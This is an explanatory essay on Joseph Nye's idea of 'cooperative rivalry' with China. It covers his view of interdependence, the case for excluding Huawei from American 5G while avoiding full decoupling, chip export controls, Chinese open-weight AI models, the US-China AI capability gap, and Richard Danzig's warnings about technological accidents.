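# Joseph Nye's "cooperative rivalry" with China and shared technology risks

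## What did Nye mean by "cooperative rivalry"?

The American political scientist Joseph Nye proposed the phrase "cooperative rivalry" in November 2018 to describe relations between the United States and China. In his view, the two countries compete in some areas, chiefly military power, trade and technology, but must cooperate in others, chiefly climate change and pandemics, and a sound policy gives equal attention to competition and cooperation. Nye offered the phrase as a replacement for "new Cold War", which he thought misleading, and he was still using "cooperative rivalry" in 2024, the year before he died.

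Nye was born in 1937 and joined the Harvard faculty in 1964. In the 1970s he and the political scientist Robert Keohane wrote *Power and Interdependence*, a study of relationships in which each side is affected by the other's actions and would suffer if the relationship ended. At the end of the 1980s he coined "soft power", the ability to get what one wants by attraction instead of coercion or payment. According to the Rhodes Trust's profile *Joseph Nye*, he ran President Carter's policy against the spread of nuclear weapons at the State Department from 1977 to 1979; chaired the National Intelligence Council, which prepares estimates for the president, in 1993 and 1994; and was an assistant secretary of defense in 1994 and 1995. In that last job he worked mostly on Asia. Many officials then saw the security treaty with Japan as a leftover of the Cold War, but Nye wanted to strengthen it.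 In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The American Century* (2024), he recalled reasoning that East Asia had three great powers and that it was "better to be part of the two than the one."

### The 2018 essay

Nye visited Beijing in October 2018, shortly after Vice President Mike Pence harshly criticized China in a speech. People there kept asking Nye whether the speech declared a new Cold War. In *The Cooperative Rivalry of US-China Relations*, Nye (2018) answered that the relationship had entered a new phase but that the Cold War was the wrong comparison.

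Nye counted four phases in US-China relations since the Second World War, the first three lasting about two decades each. Hostility followed the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops had fought each other. Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972 opened a period of limited cooperation against the Soviet Union. After the Cold War came economic engagement, and the United States helped China into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Nye dated the fourth phase, great-power rivalry, from 2017, when the Trump administration made China and Russia the main adversaries in its National Security Strategy. In later interviews he put the start a year or two earlier. He blamed both governments for the turn. Xi Jinping had dropped Deng Xiaoping's policy of keeping a low profile abroad and had ended presidential term limits, while China subsidised state firms, spied on foreign companies and made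 them hand over intellectual property to local partners. American opinion of China had soured before the 2016 election, and Nye called Trump's tariffs "gasoline poured on a smoldering fire."

Five years later Nye used the phases to dispute the political scientist Michael Beckley's description of the two countries as "enduring rivals". In Brookings' *Should the US Pursue a New Cold War with China?* (2023), the transcript of a public debate in Washington, he objected that this one label covered twenty years of shooting, twenty of de facto alliance and twenty of deepening trade. This is a fair argument that rivalry is not inevitable. It is weaker evidence that two powers can compete and cooperate at the same time, because either competition or cooperation mostly prevailed in each period, and the alliance of the 1970s rested on a common enemy. Only the 1990s came close to combining the two, when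 the Clinton administration drew China into the world economy and strengthened the alliance with Japan as insurance.

Nye used a few figures to argue against comparing the US-China rivalry to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union had aimed tens of thousands of nuclear weapons at each other and had almost no trade or cultural ties. China's nuclear force was much smaller, its trade with the United States came to half a trillion dollars a year, and more than 350,000 Chinese students and three million Chinese tourists were in the United States each year.

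Nye also objected to the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that an established power tends to go to war with a rising one out of fear, as Sparta did with Athens. Its best-known proponent, Graham Allison, counted 16 such cases since 1500, 12 of which ended in war. Nye doubted the count in a 2017 essay reprinted in his *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition* (2023). Britain let Prussia build a German empire in the nineteenth century but fought Germany in 1914, so it was unclear whether to count one case or two. Besides, German industry had overtaken Britain's by 1900, whereas in 2018 China's economy, measured in dollars, was three-fifths the size of America's. Washington therefore had time, and of the two causes Thucydides gave, one power's rise and the other's fear, it could do something about the fear.

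Nye therefore claimed that neither country poses an existential threat to the other. In the 2018 essay he gave mainly military grounds: China was not about to invade the United States, and it could not push American forces out of the Western Pacific, where most countries wanted them. He was more exact in the Brookings debate, where he argued that Hitler and Stalin wanted to destroy the United States whether or not they had nuclear weapons, while China under Xi had no such aim and no mass following abroad. China could therefore threaten America's existence only through a nuclear war, which would come from a failure to manage the competition. Matthew Turpin, a former White House official in the same debate, had just argued that a large nuclear arsenal is an existential threat by definition. The two men disagreed less than it seemed, since both saw the danger in war rather than in Chinese ideology.

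### Three kinds of interdependence

Trade figures alone would make a weak argument, because governments can cut trade. In his fuller answer, Nye distinguished between different kinds of ties linking the United States and China.

Military interdependence exists when each side can do the other terrible harm, and it leads to deterrence and a shared interest in avoiding war. The United States and the Soviet Union had a great deal of it.

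Countries can cut their economic ties, but doing so is costly. Nye (2020), in *Power and Interdependence with China*, observed that economists look at the gains both countries make from trade, while strategists ask which has gained more. Both views have merit, since a tie that enriches two countries also gives power to whichever would lose less by breaking it. Nye called this asymmetric vulnerability. In *Perspectives for a China Strategy*, Nye (2020) judged that relations between the United States and China were too symmetrical for either side to exploit it easily. One of his examples dates from 2009, when the Chinese military urged the government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish American arms sales to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that the sale would impose large costs on China too, and the government sided with the bank. Nye concluded that the United States should cut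 ties with China where security required it, for example by keeping the telecoms company Huawei out of American 5G networks, and should keep the rest.

Ecological interdependence is the kind no government can end. Nye often said that climate change and pandemics obey the laws of physics and biology rather than politics. This interdependence justifies the word "cooperative". Even if the two countries stopped trading, they would have the same reason to work together on the climate. The argument shows that cooperation is needed, but Nye left open whether governments would act on that need. In 2018 he asked whether Americans could "walk and chew gum at the same time".

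Nye did not always use the same list. An earlier version, in The Globalist's *Globalism Versus Globalization*, had four dimensions: economic, military, environmental and social. He returned repeatedly to the social dimension, meaning students, tourists and scientists, in his essays on China. In Weiss, Jo and colleagues' written debate *Should the US pursue a new Cold War with China?*, Nye compared world politics to chess on three boards. On the military board, only the United States could project force worldwide. The economic board had several great powers, among them China, Europe and Japan. On the third board, which covered climate and disease, he thought it made no sense to count powers. He advised treating the boards separately because each mixes conflict and cooperation in different proportions.

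### Power over and power with

Nye defined power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants. Usually that means getting one's way against others, which he called power over them. But a country can't achieve some outcomes alone, and for those it needs power with others, the ability to reach shared goals together. His standard example was energy. If China burns fuel more efficiently and emits less carbon dioxide, Americans benefit, so in this respect a stronger China can be good for the United States. He made the same point about Chinese public health.

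The largest countries must lead because of the economics of public goods. A global public good, such as a stable climate or freedom of the seas, benefits everyone, and nobody can be shut out of it. In the 2017 essay, "The Kindleberger Trap", Nye argued that small countries therefore have little reason to pay, because their contribution barely changes the result and they enjoy it anyway. Large countries can see the effect of what they spend. Suppose, for example, that a measure costs 10 and brings the world benefits worth 50. A country that receives 30 percent of the benefit gains 15, so it comes out ahead even if it pays the full cost. A country that receives 1 percent gains only 0.5, so it has reason to wait for others to pay.

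When there are two large countries, each has a motive to hold back. If each receives 30 percent of the benefit, each comes out 5 ahead by paying alone and 15 ahead if the other pays. Nye took the idea of this danger from the economist Charles Kindleberger, who blamed the disasters of the 1930s on the United States for replacing Britain as the leading power without taking over Britain's role in providing public goods. China might also do too little, though most people feared it would act too strongly. Nye found its record mixed. China had become the second-largest funder of UN peacekeeping and had joined UN work on Ebola and the climate, but it had also rejected an international tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. In *Globalization and Managing a Cooperative Rivalry* (China-US Focus, 2020), he told American readers that they would have to get used to sharing leadership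 on public goods with Beijing.

### The competitive half

Much of what Nye wrote about "cooperative rivalry" was about how to win. In the *Perspectives* article he listed America's advantages. The United States has two oceans and friendly neighbours, while China has borders with fourteen countries and territorial disputes with several. Shale oil and gas had turned the United States into an energy exporter, while China's imported oil crosses waters that the American navy patrols. Dollars made up 64 percent of the world's official currency reserves, and the yuan 1.1 percent. He expected the American workforce to grow by 5 percent over the next decade and a half and China's population to fall. Fifteen of the top twenty universities in a 2019 ranking from Shanghai were American, and none was Chinese.

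Nye thought allies were the most important American advantage. The United States had about sixty by treaty, while China had only a handful. Japan, the most important of these allies, forms the largest part of the "first island chain" off the Chinese coast and pays nearly three-quarters of the local costs of hosting 50,000 American troops. Nye thought China could not drive the United States from the region as long as that alliance held. But he said repeatedly that an American government might throw away its alliances and its openness to immigrants, which he also considered an asset.

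The alliances were meant to shape China's surroundings. Nye distinguished this from containment, which in the early Cold War had meant isolating the Soviet economy as well as blocking Soviet armies. In a 2024 interview with China-US Focus, he said that Washington was not trying to stop Chinese growth, only to give China more to lose from bullying. Most Asian countries want both trade with China and protection from it. When China pressures one of them, others move closer to the United States, which is why Nye often said that "only China can contain China." He had helped design such a policy in the 1990s, when the Pentagon rejected containment partly because few countries in the region would have joined and partly because treating China as an enemy would guarantee that it became one. After a visit in 2013, however, Nye reported that many Chinese officials believed containment was already American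 policy.

Nye ruled out changing China from within. In *The United States, China, and Democracy*, he argued that the old hope that trade would liberalise the country was not wholly naive, since South Korea and Taiwan had become democracies as incomes there approached $10,000 a head. But he now thought such change would take half a century or more, and that China was too big to coerce.

### Why 1914

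Nye distrusted historical analogies, but in December 2020, crediting Henry Kissinger, he wrote that the date to keep in mind was 1914, not 1945. The great powers had expected a short third Balkan war and got four years of fighting that destroyed four empires. In 2018 he had criticised people who compared China with the Kaiser's Germany, because he rejected the idea that a shift in power had made war inevitable. He used 1914 as a warning that governments can miscalculate and lose control of a crisis none of them wanted to become a general war, whereas the 1940s suggest an enemy bent on expansion that must be contained.

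Nye was thinking of a crisis over Taiwan. If China blockaded the island or an American ship sank, for example, Washington might freeze Chinese assets, and a managed rivalry could turn into a cold or hot war within days. He therefore called for procedures to avoid accidents, crisis management and constant contact between leaders. Turpin accepted the 1914 warning but, unlike Nye, concluded that openly acknowledging a cold war was the safest way to avoid a hot one.

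When Nye chaired the National Intelligence Council, he used to tell analysts to attach a box to every estimate stating what could make it wrong. In his exchange with Weiss and colleagues, he listed what could make his own estimate wrong. Besides Taiwan, he named a surge of protectionism in the United States and a slowing Chinese economy, which might lead the Communist Party to base its legitimacy on nationalism and challenge American power worldwide.

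### From "cooperative rivalry" to "competitive coexistence"

Nye was arguing for the idea before he named it. In a 2013 newspaper article, he wrote that America is sometimes more powerful when it acts with others than when it exerts power over them, and he listed climate change and pandemics among the subjects for cooperation with China. He began using the phrase "cooperative rivalry" in 2018. By 2020 he had added that cooperation and rivalry deserve equal attention, and in 2021 he cheerfully called the phrase an oxymoron.

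Nye later used several other terms for the same idea. In August 2022, in Diplomatic Courier's *America's China Challenge*, he endorsed "managed strategic competition", former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd's term. That December he wrote of "a managed competition or a cooperative rivalry" as if the two were interchangeable. At Brookings in September 2023 he spoke of "competitive coexistence" and credited it to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, but in his essay for the same debate he attributed the phrase "peaceful coexistence" to Blinken instead.

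Nye's position hardly changed as the labels did. It always included deterrence, alliances, selective separation and joint work on ecological dangers. But in 2018 he called cooperative rivalry "a better description" of the relationship, and by October 2023, in *Not destined for war*, he was calling it "a sustainable goal", which the two countries could fail to reach. He also grew less hopeful about the near term. In his 2022 article he conceded that Washington would probably have to spend more time on rivalry than on cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with giving them equal attention unless attention is distinct from time. In May 2024 he told a Hong Kong audience that the age of engagement would not return, whoever won that year's American election (Caixin, *Dialogue Between Hu Shuli and Joseph Nye on China-U.S. Relations*, 2024).

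## Why did he want Huawei out of American 5G but oppose a full technological break?

Nye thought the United States should cut some ties with China for its own security but keep most of them. His usual example of a tie to cut was Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones. 5G is the fifth generation of mobile networks, which phone companies began to switch on widely in 2019. A 5G network has base stations (the radio equipment on masts and rooftops that connects to phones) and a core of computers that directs the traffic. The supplier usually keeps updating the software for years after the sale, so a phone company has to trust the supplier for as long as the equipment runs.

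By the 2010s Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE held strong positions in the world market. If the United States relies on such connected technology, China could use it to spy on the country and gain leverage over it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The House Intelligence Committee warned about both companies in 2012, but American carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Huawei presents itself as an employee-owned research company, while American intelligence officials regard it as an extension of China's military, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei quandary shows how tech firms are vulnerable*.

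### Nye's reasons for exclusion

One of Nye's three reasons for keeping Huawei out was political control. In his June 2020 article, he wrote that Chinese companies "dare not defy the Chinese Communist Party". This argument requires only that Huawei could not refuse an order to spy for Beijing, not proof that it has ever done so.

Nye also objected to Huawei because of the network's importance. In *The U.S.-China Relationship Is At a Crossroads*, written for The National Interest during a pause in Trump's first trade war, he expected both governments to limit any dependence that endangered critical infrastructure, military readiness or political stability. He wrote that letting Huawei build American telecoms networks would be a mistake. The case against Huawei depends on both party control and the importance of the infrastructure. A Chinese toymaker is no freer than Huawei to defy the party,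 but it can do little harm, and a Swedish company can build a phone network without answering to Beijing.

Nye's remaining reason was reciprocity. China had kept Google and Facebook out for a decade, so he argued that the United States could do the same to Huawei. But if Washington bans Huawei because Beijing bans Google, it should readmit Huawei once Beijing readmits Google, even though the risk to the network would be unchanged. Reciprocity would also justify banning harmless Chinese companies wherever China shuts out their American counterparts. And it makes the ban negotiable. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Globalization* (2019), warned that Trump might bargain this way, easing restrictions on Huawei in return for trade concessions and frustrating his own security officials.

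Nye usually added that China had acted against Google and Facebook "for security reasons". He may have meant only that Beijing had no grounds to complain when Washington did the same. That is a good answer to Beijing, but not another reason to exclude Huawei.

### Who would lose more from a break

Nye thought security justified excluding Huawei, but he opposed cutting all ties with China, partly because it was not clear that the United States would come out ahead. In the National Interest article, he used figures from Kevin Rudd to test for asymmetric vulnerability, meaning whether one country would lose less than the other. The United States bought 19 percent of China's exports, while China bought 8 percent of America's, so a halt in trade would cost Chinese exporters more than twice as large a share of their sales. Americans had more direct investment at risk, with American companies holding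 $269 billion in China against $145 billion of Chinese investment in the United States. Financial ties came to more than $5 trillion, including nearly $2 trillion in Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges and $1.3 trillion in American government bonds held by the Chinese state. Nye concluded that the United States did not have all the leverage and that China knew this.

These figures are only a rough guide to vulnerability. In *Power and Interdependence*, Keohane and Nye distinguished the immediate harm of losing a tie from the harm that remains after a country has looked for substitutes, and they used "vulnerability" only for the lasting harm. An export share shows the immediate loss, but it is little help in judging the lasting harm to, for example, an American factory that depends on a cheap mineral only Chinese companies refine.

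### Trade as a restraint on war

Nye also believed that shared losses could help keep the peace. In a *Financial Times* essay of February 2020, he used the term "entanglement" for cases where a government holds back from an attack because it would also suffer. Theories of deterrence usually focus on the threat of punishment and on defences strong enough to make an attack fail. Nye wanted them to include entanglement as well, and gave the example of China's central bank, which successfully opposed selling dollars in 2009. He reasoned similarly about a Chinese cyberattack on the American power grid. The damage would reach China through trade, and the Communist Party's legitimacy depends heavily on economic growth. He allowed that a precise attack on a minor target might not hurt China much.

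The 2009 case is good evidence that entanglement exists, because the bank objected because of China's own losses. But the dispute was over arms sales to Taiwan, and a government might accept far greater losses in a war for the island.

Nye admitted that trade had failed to prevent war in 1914 and in 1941. He wrote that Norman Angell and others before the First World War were wrong to think economic ties had made war impossible, but right that those ties had made it much more expensive. Most of Europe's leaders expected a short war and so misjudged how expensive it would be. Nye also pointed out that the American embargo on exports to Japan had helped bring about the attack on Pearl Harbor, because Japanese leaders feared their country would be strangled if they did not take the risk.

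The Japanese case shows the danger of embargoes as well as the danger of trusting trade to prevent war. A government that expects to lose something vital has a reason to act early, and once trade has stopped, it has less to lose by fighting. Anyone who defends tight controls on chips, as Nye later did, has to consider whether Beijing might come to see those controls as Tokyo saw the embargo.

### Where Nye drew the line

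Nye judged restrictions by their purpose as well as their size. In July 2020, in China-US Focus, he accepted limits on particular technologies and companies for security reasons, but objected to disrupting commercial supply chains to do damage or gain political influence. He thought some separation was inevitable, but feared a "stampede" in which each restriction provoked another until both countries ended up with full protectionism. He therefore wanted the two governments to negotiate a "floor" under the relationship. He pointed to a proposal by American and Chinese economists for the governments to bargain over reciprocity in some areas and, in others, for each to adjust its own policies with as little harm as possible.

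By 2024 Nye was borrowing an image from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who wanted a high fence around a small yard, meaning strict controls on a few technologies. In an interview with China-US Focus, Nye cited the exclusion of Huawei and the limits on exporting the most sensitive chips as examples of such selective decoupling. He thought broad decoupling would devastate the American, Chinese and world economies.

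That spring he chaired unofficial talks in Beijing between an American group and a group of scholars and retired officials assembled by the Communist Party's Central Party School. Nye (2024) reported in *US-China cooperation remains possible* that the participants agreed to sort economic disputes into three "buckets". They would agree to disagree on security. Normal trade in goods and services would follow international rules. Disputes over subsidies and excess industrial capacity fell in between, and the governments would negotiate them case by case.

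The group's buckets were not binding, and they leave open the hardest question, which is who decides what counts as security. The Chinese participants saw the American chip controls as an attempt to slow their country's growth. The Americans replied that the controls affected only a small portion of the chip trade. That reply was weak because the most advanced chips can matter far more to a country's AI industry than their share of trade suggests.

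Nye argued in 2020 and again in May 2021 that Chinese technology no longer depended only on imitation, so American success would depend more on improvements at home than on sanctions. In the 2021 essay, he recalled that President Eisenhower had used the shock of the Soviet Sputnik satellite in the 1950s to win funding for education, infrastructure and new technologies.

A few products can illustrate the rule, although Nye did not work through them in this way himself. A Huawei base station belongs in the security bucket, because its maker cannot refuse the Chinese Communist Party and the network is critical infrastructure. Advanced chips go from American designers to Chinese buyers, so the arguments against Huawei don't apply to them. The case for controlling them depends on what the Chinese military could do with them, which would justify limits on the chips that train powerful AI systems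 but not on those in washing machines. Consumer goods such as shirts belong under ordinary trade rules, and subsidised electric cars would go to case-by-case negotiation. Electric cars can also raise a security dispute, because modern cars collect data. The Biden administration stopped internet-connected cars sold in the United States from sending data to China. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, approved of this step in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026).

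Many people in Washington could accept Nye's rule without agreeing on a single restriction. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, described this problem in his foreword to *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”* (2022), a study by the former Pentagon official Jon Bateman. Many of the people Schmidt talked to in Washington wanted some separation that stopped short of harming American interests, but he found little clarity or agreement on whether that meant cutting 15 percent of the ties or 85 percent. Bateman noted that American law gives officials vast discretion, since they need only invoke an elastic term such as "national security". For competition over strategic industries, he proposed a more demanding test, under which the government would restrict a technology where China seems close to a unique, strategically significant and lasting advantage, and use the time gained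 to invest at home. Like Nye, he put investment first, and he feared that Washington could set off a decoupling it could not control.

### The objection from "weaponized interdependence"

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) gave a less comfortable account of economic ties, based on the shape of global networks. Many networks grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can collect information from what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and shut adversaries out (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman tested the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

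If Farrell and Newman are right, Rudd's totals measure the wrong thing, because two countries can trade equal amounts while one controls a hub the other cannot do without. Entanglement also becomes less reliable, since a state with a chokepoint may be able to do great harm while suffering little itself. The theory also explains the fight over Huawei differently. In their article on 5G, Farrell and Newman described American officials who saw the company's rise as an attempt to reverse America's past domination of global communications.

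Nye answered this type of argument in the *Financial Times* essay, though he did not name Farrell and Newman. He wrote that strategists who look only at how a state can use economic vulnerability as a weapon may miss how the same ties stabilise deterrence. He accepted that the ties have strategic disadvantages, and that if China's long-term aim were to destroy the United States, as Hitler's Germany might have wished to, the less interdependence the better.

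Nye's case for keeping most ties therefore depends on his judgement that China has no such aim. But a chokepoint is also useful to a government with modest aims, such as winning a trade dispute. In 2025 Farrell and Newman argued, in Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, that the United States was now coming under such pressure itself. Nye shows that cutting every tie would sacrifice something of value, but his answer gives little help in identifying the ties that China could exploit. Farrell and Newman did not favour a complete break either, and published *The Folly of Decoupling From China* in 2020.

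### What a break might cost, and what sanctions did to Huawei

Nye called the costs of complete decoupling "enormous" in December 2020, but gave no estimate. McFaul, who takes a similar position under the heading "Selective, not Total, Decoupling", gives a figure of more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over ten years. That is about $100 billion a year in an economy of roughly $30 trillion, or a third of one percent. But sales are not the same as national income, and the figure leaves out what Americans would pay to replace Chinese goods, so it is too narrow to show how severe the economic damage from a full break would be.

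McFaul's other arguments do not depend on the estimate. He argues that the United States and its allies could not isolate Russia's much smaller economy after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so they should expect less success against China. Developing countries would keep buying cheap Chinese cars and AI models. China would also have less to lose by invading Taiwan if it had already lost its American trade. This last argument applies Nye's point about entanglement to the most dangerous case.

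There is better evidence on Huawei, because the United States not only excluded it from American networks but also tried to cut it off from American technology. It put Huawei and more than 150 of its affiliates on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that cannot buy controlled American goods without a licence. Ryan and Burman (2024) studied the results in *The United States–China 'tech war'*. Huawei's phone business collapsed first. Its share of the world smartphone market fell from 18.4 percent in the second quarter of 2020 to 8.9 percent by the fourth, and was 3.6 percent in November 2023. Huawei had sold 5G phones in 2019, but the phones it launched in August 2021 could use only 4G networks.

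Huawei's network business held up much better than its phone business. It remained a leading supplier of 5G base stations, and Ryan and Burman found that many allies and third countries were choosing its cheaper equipment despite American pressure. The sanctions did the most damage to consumer phones, while the equipment that had originally worried Washington kept selling abroad. Under Nye's rule, the phone losses are hard to count as a success unless the purpose was to weaken Huawei as a company, and he had warned against disrupting supply chains merely to cause damage.

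Huawei then recovered some of what it had lost. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60, a phone whose processor, developed with the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, was more advanced than outsiders thought China could make. By August 2025 Huawei claimed to have built an entire technological ecosystem without American technology, according to *Backfire* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank ITIF. ITIF estimated that the controls cost American companies more than $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024.

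Analysts disagree about why Huawei recovered. ITIF argues that the controls backfired, noting that Huawei had been preparing for them since 2012, increased its research spending proportionally more than any other major technology company, and received large sums from the Chinese state. *The Re-Emergence of Huawei*, published by AEI, a conservative think tank, blames inconsistent enforcement, which let the company obtain foreign chips and machinery well into 2023. The first explanation favours Nye's emphasis on investment at home, while the second favours tighter controls. The recovery alone cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody can observe how Huawei would have done without sanctions. It does show how vulnerability in Keohane and Nye's sense can shrink, since a company that finds substitutes is harder to threaten again.

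### The line in November 2026

Two disputes in November 2026, after Nye's death, show how difficult the line he drew is to hold. One concerned Chinese companies' use of advanced chips outside China. Washington has controlled exports of these chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, for example in Malaysia. A new rule from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), aims to stop this.

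The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units on the government's processing-performance scale, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

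The yard is still small in the sense that few products are restricted, but the restrictions now reach into other countries, some of which have good relations with Washington and trade heavily with Beijing. The same bureau had also relaxed some controls. In January 2026 it replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, under strict conditions, for direct sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's powerful H200, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. There was little sign of a negotiated floor. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that the administration issued the November rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi during a fragile trade truce.

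The other dispute concerned technology coming into the United States. Chinese developers publish many of their AI models as open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and modify. On November 20 the Republican chairmen of two House committees compared these models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which they described as cheap, good enough, and soon too widespread to remove. Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models without having paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

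Nye's reasons for excluding Huawei apply only partly to these models. Their developers answer to the same party as Huawei. But once an American company downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer has no continuing access to it, unlike a telecoms supplier that sends software updates. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of data going directly to China, but they were more worried that a model might behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. Most of the models' uses are also not critical infrastructure. For example, an error in summarizing an Airbnb complaint does not endanger the country.

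Nye's rule would therefore suggest keeping Chinese models out of power grids and defence work while letting Airbnb use them. Despite their alarm, the chairmen recommend something fairly close to this. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that they would bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and that they want an American open-weight programme to compete with them. Enforcing even this limited ban would be harder than removing Huawei's base stations, which engineers can find on masts, because a developer can modify a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

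## Where did AI fit: a contest, a shared danger, or both?

Nye treated AI as both a contest and a shared danger, but his emphasis shifted toward the danger. In 2020 and 2021 he wrote about AI mainly as a field in which China might overtake the United States, and he raised the danger only by quoting another writer. By 2024 he described the dangers himself and gave them more space than the contest.

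### Data, engineers and chips

In June 2020 Nye noted that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were three of the seven giant companies of the AI age. He wrote that "some experts" thought China could reach its goal, citing *AI Superpowers*, a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. Most modern AI is machine learning, in which a program improves by finding patterns in large amounts of data. China had the world's largest internet audience and few privacy rules to stop companies from using the data they collected. The experts also thought that further progress would depend more on many competent engineers than on a few brilliant scientists. Nye added that machine learning is a general-purpose technology. Like electricity, it can change many industries at once, so Chinese gains would matter well beyond the technology business.

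A year later, in *The logic of US-China competition*, Nye repeated the 2030 goal and the point about general-purpose technology but left out the argument about data.

In July 2024 Nye wrote a column on AI for Project Syndicate, *AI and National Security*, which the Oman Observer also ran as *Artificial intelligence and national security*. He had just attended the summer meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, which brings together former officials, academics, business people and journalists. He wrote that AI needs data, engineers and computing power. In his account, China had many bright young engineers and plenty of data, though ideology limited some of it. It was furthest behind in the advanced chips that supply computing power, because American export controls restricted its access to them. Nye reported a consensus among the experts at Aspen that China was a year or two behind the United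 States, and he warned that the situation was volatile.

American developers have stayed ahead, but by less than the Aspen experts thought. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many test results into one index, found that every leading model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, so an estimate of one year was plausible in 2024 but two years was too long, at least for released models.

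The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar figure, judging DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by April 2026, to be about eight months behind. CAISI scores each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then uses the difference to calculate the odds that the model will solve the task. Each additional 200 points of ability triples those odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results and included some that are not public.

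Other measures make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the two countries' best models 2.7 percent apart. But a difference in scores doesn't measure how long one country lags behind the other, and tests that all the top models nearly master don't reveal large differences on other tasks. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek by only 96 percent to 90 on graduate-level science questions, but by 78 to 44 on rewriting programs in another programming language.

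The gap also changes with each release. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, fell from third in the world on one index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, after American companies released newer models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Its successor took 93 days to match one closed American model and still trailed the best by 11 or 12 points on an index of general ability, as EconoTimes reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

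Nye's judgement about chips has held up best. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Its rival Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of a new flagship model. One source partly blamed American companies' growing success in preventing distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

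Nye's list of three resources does not include distillation. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post by tilmanr and Schaeffer (1 December 2026), divides China's AI capabilities into homegrown ones and ones derived from the United States. The homegrown capabilities come from China's own computing power, talent and data, which is almost exactly Nye's list. The derived ones come through routes such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If the derived share is large, China's position a few months behind partly reflects how fast its companies can learn from American models, and they might fall further back if that route closed.

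The 2020 argument about data now looks weak. Chinese companies have vast records of what people buy and watch, but the data they reportedly struggle to obtain are answers from American models. The argument about engineers looks stronger. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than an American model of similar ability on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared them, and its engineers worked under a shortage of chips. China has four years left to become the world leader by 2030, and it had not led by Epoch AI's measure.

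### Danzig's *Technology Roulette*

In both 2020 and 2021, Nye quoted the same passage from *Technology Roulette* (2018) by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. Danzig wrote the paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, about what happens when many armed forces seek a technological edge at once.

Danzig accepted that the American military had good reasons to seek superiority, and that superiority helps to deter attacks. But deterrence only influences deliberate decisions, so a stronger military does not prevent accidents. In an interview, Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), he said that "error is as important as malevolence." He thought accidents were likely because the new systems are complex and opaque and interact in ways their designers cannot foresee, and he pointed to experience with nuclear weapons,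 aviation and computer networks. Seeking superiority can even add to the danger, since other countries soon copy an innovation and many of them will spend less on safety.

A country has a stake in how safely its rivals handle their own technology. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a pathogen or an AI system, the harm could reach Americans whatever the balance of power. Danzig called such technologies "global not just in their distribution, but also in their consequences", and he wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of theirs. He proposed agreed systems for reporting accidents, shared controls, common plans for emergencies, norms and treaties.

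Nye quoted that list but left out Danzig's domestic recommendations. Danzig wanted the Pentagon to shift some of its effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents, and to design systems from the start so that failures do less harm. He did not think these steps would eliminate the risk or even keep it from growing.

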